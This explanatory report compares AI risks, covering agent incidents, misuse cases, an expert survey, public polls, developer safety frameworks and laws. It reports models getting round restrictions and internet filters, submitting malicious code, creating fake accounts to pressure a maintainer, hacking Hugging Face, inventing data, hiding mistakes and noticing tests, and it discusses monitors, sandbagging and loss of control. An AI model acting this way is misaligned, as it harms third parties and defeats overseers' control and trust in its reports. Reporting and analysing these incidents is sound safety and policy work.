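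A different internal model, which OpenAI had designed to work for very long periods, was told to post its results only in the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions suggested. Other participants then used its method to set new records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the tests before deployment missed such failures because they were meant for models that work for shorter periods. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every failure, so developers also need limited releases and close monitoring.

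The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The models in PropensityBench showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. In its own assessment, Anthropic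 called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Documented misuse

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent and pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

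Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This common behavioural fault made the misuse harder because the attackers had to check Claude's claims. Developers have good reasons to stop models from making things up, but a more honest model would also be more useful to attackers unless it refused to help them.

Misuse can also be technically simple. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images of women and children that people had made with its Grok model. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok* (2026), states that people were using such images to harass women and girls online. The model's tendency to produce the images on request was part of the problem, so the case involves a disposition as well as malicious users.

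Harm is easier to establish with non-consensual sexual images than in the lawsuits over suicide, because making and sharing such an image directly wrongs the person it depicts. An investigator doesn't have to reconstruct the victim's state of mind or determine how a chatbot's reply affected it.

### Comparing the harm so far

The table compares the main cases. Capability has no separate row because a capability causes harm only when a person misuses it or a model uses it in an unintended way. Hacking skill contributed to both the espionage campaign and the attack on Hugging Face.

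| Kind of risk | Case | Evidence of harm | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday behaviour | Deaths and delusions among chatbot users | Families' accounts and transcripts; apparent cases in Anthropic's data | How many would have come to harm anyway |
| Severe behaviour | Attack on Hugging Face | A confirmed break-in and access to private data | How often agents would do this under normal safeguards |
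| Misuse | Espionage with Claude | A small number of organisations breached | How much the attackers could have done without a model |
| Misuse | Sexual images made with Grok | Sexual images of real people made without their consent | How many people were affected |

None of these cases comes near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The arguments for prioritising catastrophic misuse and for prioritising severe misalignment therefore both still depend on forecasts rather than past harm. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can cause a serious security breach by themselves, but the confirmed damage was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and that the attack had not affected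 its other customer-facing services.

Everyday chatbot behaviour may already have caused more deaths than the other cases in the table, none of which is known to have killed anyone. But this depends on allegations that no court has upheld in the cases described here. Someone who requires proof of cause would therefore rank confirmed misuse above chatbot behaviour, though someone willing to act on strong suspicion might do the reverse. Requiring proof also gives more weight to harms that leave clear evidence, such as a stolen file or an image, than to gradual changes in someone's thinking.

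The number of known incidents also depends on what companies disclose. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. By that definition, the German wiki should have been reported, but existing rules don't clearly require it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fall into either category.

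On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled people about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

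Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested that claim. If it is right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew about. To estimate how often such incidents occur, a researcher would also need to know how many test runs had no such incident.

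## What experts and the public rank highest

Nobody has observed the worst that flattery or biological weapons might do, so incidents so far can't show how the two risks compare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the 24 classes of risk in the MIT repository.

The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion in rounds. Experts answer anonymously, so a famous professor's view carries no extra weight, and they can explain their answers. After seeing the spread of answers and the comments, each expert can revise. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

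For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table defines the levels for two of the scale's ten areas of harm.

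| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A risk's severity score is the average severity level, weighted by the points on each level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with 20 points on level 1, 30 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 15 on level 4 and 5 on level 5 scores 2.55.

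Each step between levels counts equally in the score, although going from level 3 to level 5 multiplies deaths by at least 10,000. A risk certain to cause substantial harm would score 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing almost nothing or killing more than a million people. The estimated chance of catastrophe is therefore often more informative than the score.

### How the main risks compare

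The table covers the five risks with the highest severity scores and misalignment, which the MIT scheme describes as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. The 17% for misalignment is calculated from Saeri and colleagues' report that mitigations lowered the figure by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same, with mitigations |
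|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 at most | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The top five scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means little. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but they are also uncertain. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The experts therefore rate severe behavioural risk fairly close to the worst kinds of misuse.

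They also expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe by a little under half, both for misalignment and for weapons and cyberattacks. That is some evidence against the idea that misuse is easier to fix, though the study didn't cover how hard each risk would be to reduce.

The top-ranked risk, "dangerous capabilities", combines capability and behavioural risks. The definition that experts saw includes deception, manipulation and self-proliferation, and it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. An expert who feared a model that deceives its developers could have classed this under dangerous capabilities or under misalignment. The 21.5% result therefore doesn't show that experts rank capability risk above behavioural risk, because the figure doesn't separate what models can do from what they tend to do.

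Competitive dynamics differs from the other entries because it harms people indirectly. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. For example, a company racing its competitors may fail to guard against a weapon or make a chatbot too agreeable.

False information is the closest of the five to an everyday behavioural risk. Its definition covers AI systems that inadvertently spread falsehoods, which would include a chatbot that confirms a user's mistaken belief. Its place in the top five supports the case for giving such faults more attention. However, at least one expert took the category to include deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose, so some of the 12.8% may be about misuse.

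### Overreliance: 20th for severity, 8th for concern

The experts also chose up to three risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and misplaced trust in them, came 8th, but only 20th by severity score.

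Although overreliance ranked eighth, at least 78% of experts left it out of their three choices, since the risks in joint fourth place had 21.6% each. The gap of 12 places still needs explaining, and Saeri and colleagues offer two possibilities. People outside the field may have chosen overreliance because it was prominent in their minds, or experts may have cared about things that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

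Prominence is a plausible explanation because different people answered the two questions. Everyone could name overreliance as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it, 111 of the 272, rated its severity. The timing also fits, since the first round began in September 2025, weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and the same month his father testified to the US Senate. One expert pasted part of a news report about the testimony into a comment.

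The study's data are public, so it should be possible to test this explanation by checking whether the 111 specialists chose overreliance less often than everyone else. If they chose it just as often, its prominence among outsiders couldn't account for the gap.

The results don't fit well with the idea that people simply name whatever they work on. Overreliance did have the eighth-largest group of specialists, but weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only the sixteenth-largest, and lack of transparency, which had the largest, didn't make the top five.

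There is better evidence that the scale misses part of what worries people. Its ten areas of harm include property damage, privacy and democratic norms, but not mental health, dependence, friendship or the ability to think for oneself. An expert who worried about those things had to express them as one of the harms listed. One expert rated the severity of overreliance by the money lost, noting that a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations could easily cost someone $10,000.

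An expert who named overreliance as a top concern reasoned differently. This person set aside likely harms that institutions would probably bring under control, such as data leaks, and looked for harms that would be hard to prevent or reverse. They chose overreliance because it "evolves silently" and reinforces itself. The severity scale doesn't account for how hard a harm is to prevent, and it mentions irreversibility only in its descriptions of the greatest damage. The researchers picked only a few comments on each risk, so these two may not be typical, but they show how a reasonable person could rank overreliance low on one question and high on the other.

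In their comments, the experts also scattered chatbot harms across categories, much as existing taxonomies do. The comment about Adam Raine appeared under competitive dynamics, on the theory that competition leads companies to build chatbots that say whatever keeps people talking. Another expert put suicides linked to the use of AI as a therapist under loss of human agency. A third mentioned sycophancy as an example of brittle behaviour, which falls under lack of robustness. This scattering could lower both of overreliance's ranks, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it means that neither rank measures everyday behavioural risk as a whole.

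The problem of slow harm is clearer for loss of human agency, the other class in the same domain. One specialist put the chance of catastrophe at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expert expected the problem to be badly neglected until 2030, even though those years might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes. A five-year forecast would largely miss harm that people could prevent by 2030 but would only suffer later.

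Neither ranking of overreliance is strong evidence on its own. The scale that put it twentieth does not measure dependence directly, so that rank is poor evidence that dependence on chatbots is unimportant. Its eighth place in the other ranking is evidence that a fair number of experts are worried, but their worry may only reflect news coverage.

### Why every risk looks dangerous

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%. The business-as-usual estimates imply at least a 21.5% chance of some catastrophe by 2030, because the overall chance can't be lower than the highest estimate for a single risk. If the 18 risks were independent, it would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated.

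MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, notes that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper is more careful and describes its percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not real-world frequencies. There are several reasons to think the percentages are too high, at least for what most people would call a catastrophe.

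The financial threshold for a catastrophe is $100 billion in losses over five years, or $20 billion a year worldwide. One expert argued that AI-assisted fraud already costs more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall. These would be serious problems, but few people would consider them as bad as a million deaths.

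The instructions also pushed answers up, because MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached that level in any one of ten types of harm. The rule also puts diffuse risks at a disadvantage, because moderate harm in eight areas scores no higher than moderate harm in one.

Averaging also lets a minority determine the result. If nine experts give a risk no chance of catastrophe and a tenth gives it 50%, the average is 5%. People who have to divide points among categories also tend to put a few in each, and an even split across five categories would give catastrophe 20%.

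AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer, is the clearest sign that the method contributes to the 5% floor. The scale has no column for harm to AI systems, experts struggled to apply it, and one was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described was nothing. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts for this reason, but it is still one of the 24 risks that supposedly have more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even after mitigation.

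The choice of experts also affects the results. They all work on AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Superforecasters tend to give lower probabilities than specialists, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though much of the gap between these figures and the survey's comes from the tournaments' stricter definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths.

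It is also unclear how much of the danger experts attributed to AI would exist without it. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered whether the answers would have changed much if the questions had covered all sources of risk. If not, the experts may have been associating AI with dangers that already existed. Environmental harm is a likely example, since one expert described it as already severe before AI.

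Most of these problems affect the percentages more than the order, but the order is also less reliable because different groups rated different risks. A gap between the ratings for weapons and overreliance could partly reflect differences between the people who study them. The researchers could have reduced this problem by having every expert rate two or three of the same risks, which would have shown whether some groups were more pessimistic in general.

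Each level also covers a very wide range of harm. In the earlier invented example, flattery caused 520 deaths a year, or 2,600 over five years. That would be "severe" on the Delphi scale, the same level as 900,000 deaths. A developer dividing a safety budget between two risks that far apart would need a finer scale.

### What the public worries about

Members of the public know more about what it is like to use a chatbot, or to have a friend who prefers one to human company, than about the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. The experts in the Delphi study considered AI users and the people affected by AI systems the most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, so the public's priorities deserve some weight.

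The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares answers that 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts gave to the same questions in 2024. Similar shares of the two groups, 66% of the public and 70% of the experts, were extremely or very concerned that people would get inaccurate information from AI. More of the public than of the experts were that concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people (57% compared with 37%) and to job losses (56% compared with 25%).

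The agreement on inaccurate information is consistent with the Delphi top five, which includes false information. The disagreement on relationships suggests that a panel of experts could underrate companionship and dependence even if its severity scale had a column for them. But Pew's experts were people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and many probably didn't specialise in risk. The poll also predates the lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots and the agent break-ins of 2026, so experts and the public may both have changed their minds since.

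Poll respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk on a list, so a high level of concern doesn't necessarily mean a high priority. The Delphi experts, by contrast, could choose only three risks. A poll question about "less connection between people" also doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that encourages dependence, which is a behavioural risk, and the general effect of spending more time with machines, which is not.

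Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

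The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. These results are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so every new fear displaces an old one.

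The headline study is weaker evidence about companies and governments, which have to divide limited staff and computing power between catastrophic risks and other work. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. To find out whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other work, researchers would have to look at budgets, staff and release decisions.

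## What companies and governments treat as a top risk

A developer's safety rules are better evidence of its priorities than surveys of what people say they fear, because following the rules can cost the developer money. The most important part of the rules is the response they require to a bad test result. Some results oblige the developer to hold a model back, while others only go into a published report.

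### The risks OpenAI tracks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models and for choosing safeguards based on the results. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered four kinds of capability: persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and could release it only if every rating was medium or low with safeguards in place.

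On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which dropped persuasion as a tracked category. Ten days later it finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. Under the second version, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, net new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or irremediable. The risk must also be plausible, meaning there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause the harm, and measurable, meaning OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

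Three categories passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

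Critics thought OpenAI was dropping persuasion just as models were getting better at it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* in April 2025 that this made the decision look like a mistake. OpenAI held that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

The later trials by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support both sides. They show that researchers can measure persuasion quite precisely and that ordinary model updates can change it. But under OpenAI's rules, a risk counts as measurable only if tests can track severe harm, and nobody knows how many points of movement on a policy question would amount to severe harm.

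A large risk can also fail the tests. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in the same update, partly because researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A category may therefore be missing because good evaluations are scarce or other safeguards exist, as well as because of a judgement about severity.

The old framework included persuasion, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update. GPT-4o had already received a medium rating for persuasion, which allowed its release. The category also measured how well a model could change people's minds, whereas the update's fault was a tendency to agree with them. The second version of the framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and flattery isn't such an increase.

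### Where everyday behaviour went

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with persuasion in three other ways: its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. The last two are aimed at propagandists, so only the Model Spec has much to do with a chatbot that manipulates or flatters someone on its own initiative.

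OpenAI does test for everyday behavioural risks. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. The following month, the GPT-5.1 system card (the safety report published with the model) included both. But these tests are separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets no emotional reliance score that would oblige the company to delay a release. OpenAI can still choose to delay one, as it promised after the GPT-4o update.

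The framework puts severe behavioural risks in a second list, of "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track as closely. These include sandbagging and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI defines each as an "ability and propensity", so dispositions have a formal place in the framework.

If a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category and OpenAI finds that it tends to undermine safeguards, the company must show that its protections would still work. It can do this by arguing that the model's values are sound, that people and other AI systems would catch bad behaviour, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. A model that deceived its overseers but had no dangerous capabilities wouldn't trigger this requirement.

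This arrangement makes sense for preventing catastrophes, since a weak model can't cause one by itself, but it makes less sense for a chatbot that can do harm only through conversation.

Even for the tracked risks, the rules leave OpenAI some discretion. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes recommendations that top management can reject, though a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

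### The law put manipulation back on the list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but EU law requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with that law and a California law on frontier models. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

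About a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from one framework, a similar risk, harmful manipulation, appeared in another. The new entry is much weaker than the others. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. All its specific examples are misuse or close to it, such as influence operations and election interference.

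Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch a propaganda campaign, since a campaign needs many accounts or messages and wouldn't show up in a single test conversation. Monitoring is a worse substitute for testing whether a model manipulates ordinary users. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a developer can measure such manipulation before release.

The document also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both the EU's term and California's "catastrophic risk". Its definition includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Deaths linked to flattery would happen one at a time, in unrelated conversations, so even 500 in a year would not count as a single incident.

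Loss of control is the severe behavioural risk on the list, but OpenAI defines its tiers mostly by what a model is able to do. A model in the second tier can reliably avoid detection and could exploit gaps in monitoring if it had an incentive to. By that measure, a model that could evade its monitors but never tries ranks as more dangerous than one that often tries and gets caught. OpenAI says most of these tiers may change substantially.

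In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

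The two companies had access to much the same published research, so their disagreement seems to be more about judgement than evidence. It is also narrower than it looks, because Google DeepMind's threshold concerns a capability and requires severe harm. A chatbot that talked a few patients out of their medication would fall well below it.

### What the European code requires

The European Commission's code for advanced models requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control can arise from a model's misalignment, deception or resistance to having its goals changed, so the code gives severe behavioural risk the same formal status as weapons risks.

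Everyday behavioural risks such as flattery mostly fall outside the code's definition of harmful manipulation. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that flatters a billion people affects a large population, but it doesn't target that population or follow a strategy. Each reply goes to one person, and the harm is a side effect of pleasing them. A lawyer could perhaps argue that optimising a product for engagement is strategic, but most flattery would still not meet the definition.

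Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions public mental health as something to consider. A developer could therefore decide that emotional dependence is a systemic risk and set a limit for it. It could also decide that emotional dependence is not a systemic risk, but it must treat the four named risks as systemic.

The code also requires developers to report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the kind of harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

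| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A security breach has a tighter reporting deadline than a death, but that doesn't necessarily mean the breach is considered the worse harm. Officials who hear quickly about a power cut or a stolen model may still be able to contain it, and a model's role in a breach is usually easier to establish than its role in a suicide. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, so a psychotic episode could qualify.

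Developers can report only the harm they know about. Computer logs can record a break-in, but a company may first hear of a user's death from a lawsuit filed months later. Even a developer that promptly reported every case it knew of would miss those that no family or doctor connected with a chatbot. The Next Web notes that the reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Outside researchers therefore can't readily use them to estimate how common such harm is.

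### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely more on regular published reports in which it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. These reports have a separate section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, so Anthropic treats severe behavioural risk as a main subject.

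The evaluation group METR reviewed that section in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

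In the formula for expected harm, this amounts to saying that the risk is low because A, the chance that the model can cause the harm, is low. Nobody has shown that D, the chance that it acts harmfully if it can, is also low. This argument weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic will need better evidence about dispositions if it wants to make the same claim about much stronger models.

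This is a good reason to give severe misalignment high priority even while the measured risk is low. It has very little bearing on flattery or dependence, because present models are already capable enough to do harm in those ways.

### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the clearest evidence of what will make a developer stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's 18 August announcement to the agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

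The September pause began with an agent that was supposed to work offline, using a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had based its safety argument on the assumption that the model couldn't access the live internet.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
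|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | The attack and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reaching the internet during training |

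Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that news of the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one incident, the agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information.

Model behaviour triggered the first and third pauses and contributed to the second, which is strong evidence that developers don't act only on capability tests. Capability still mattered a great deal. Reaching a public chatbot was harmless in itself, but it was alarming because the agent had got past a barrier meant to contain much more dangerous behaviour. If a small, weak model had done the same, OpenAI would probably have fixed the filter and carried on.

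The incidents can also be interpreted as security failures. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented them. On this view, the problem was what the models were able to do in their environments, and tighter restrictions would have solved it. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was a combination of weak controls and models that had advanced faster than expected. The two interpretations are largely compatible, since a company that can't yet train a model not to look for a way out has more reason to strengthen its security.

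A Critical rating also did not prevent release. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went on to release models with that rating.

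OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models when they use tools, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that such monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

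None of the three pauses concerned flattery, dependence or users' mental health. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after releasing it, but that was a change to a product, and research on the next models continued.

### New rules for misconduct

In August OpenAI also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as tests of the finished model.

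OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still writing the framework for them.

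OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions before employees can use it outside the research environment. The company says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safety work wasn't finished.

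A bad disposition can therefore delay a model well before its public release. But the revised framework doesn't seem to have been published yet. In mid-November OpenAI was still rating its new models by the 2025 categories, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI has also started to publish reports of model misconduct that harmed nobody. It released six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Fried and Sabin describe one model that searched public code for leaked access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Another hid its mistakes and made up missing historical data.

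Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, with no fixed deadline. The reports are public, unlike those under the European code, but OpenAI made this rule itself and can drop it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction.

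The new framework focuses on models that act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. A chatbot that praises a bad decision falls outside that focus. Inventing data is a fairly ordinary fault, so its inclusion suggests OpenAI takes small signs of dishonesty in agents more seriously than it used to.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Governments have mostly dealt with everyday behavioural risks through consumer and child protection. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Their operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must direct users at risk to crisis services. If someone could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must make clear that it is a machine.

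If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, has similar requirements on suicide and regular reminders, and they apply to users of all ages.

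These laws regulate behaviour without a capability threshold, so they apply to a simple companion app as much as to the most advanced model. They cover only some behaviour. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards that operators hand out unpredictably to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The final law also does not stop a chatbot from agreeing with an adult who wants to stop taking blood-pressure tablets.

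The reminders may not do much either, because people attached to a chatbot usually already know that it is a program. Legislators may have chosen break reminders because it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a reminder appeared than whether a chatbot fosters dependence.

China has gone further towards regulating the disposition itself. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would forbid companies from designing such services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Watching for dependence also means analysing people's emotions, which is a serious intrusion on privacy, particularly if the authorities can get the results.

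OpenAI's lobbying follows the same division. In a policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and separately supported SB 1119, a California bill to protect young people who talk to them.

### Does the division make sense?

The frontier frameworks now cover catastrophic behaviour along with weapons and cyberattacks, and leave everyday behaviour mostly to product policy and consumer law. This division makes sense because catastrophic harm has to be prevented in advance, since nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. When everyday behaviour harms a family, a court can award damages, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful.

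Frontier frameworks would also miss many harmful chatbots because they apply only to the most advanced models. Smaller models flatter people too, and a companion app can make someone dependent without using a frontier model. Consumer law covers the product whatever model it runs on, and child protection agencies know more about vulnerable teenagers than a panel set up to judge biological weapons tests does.

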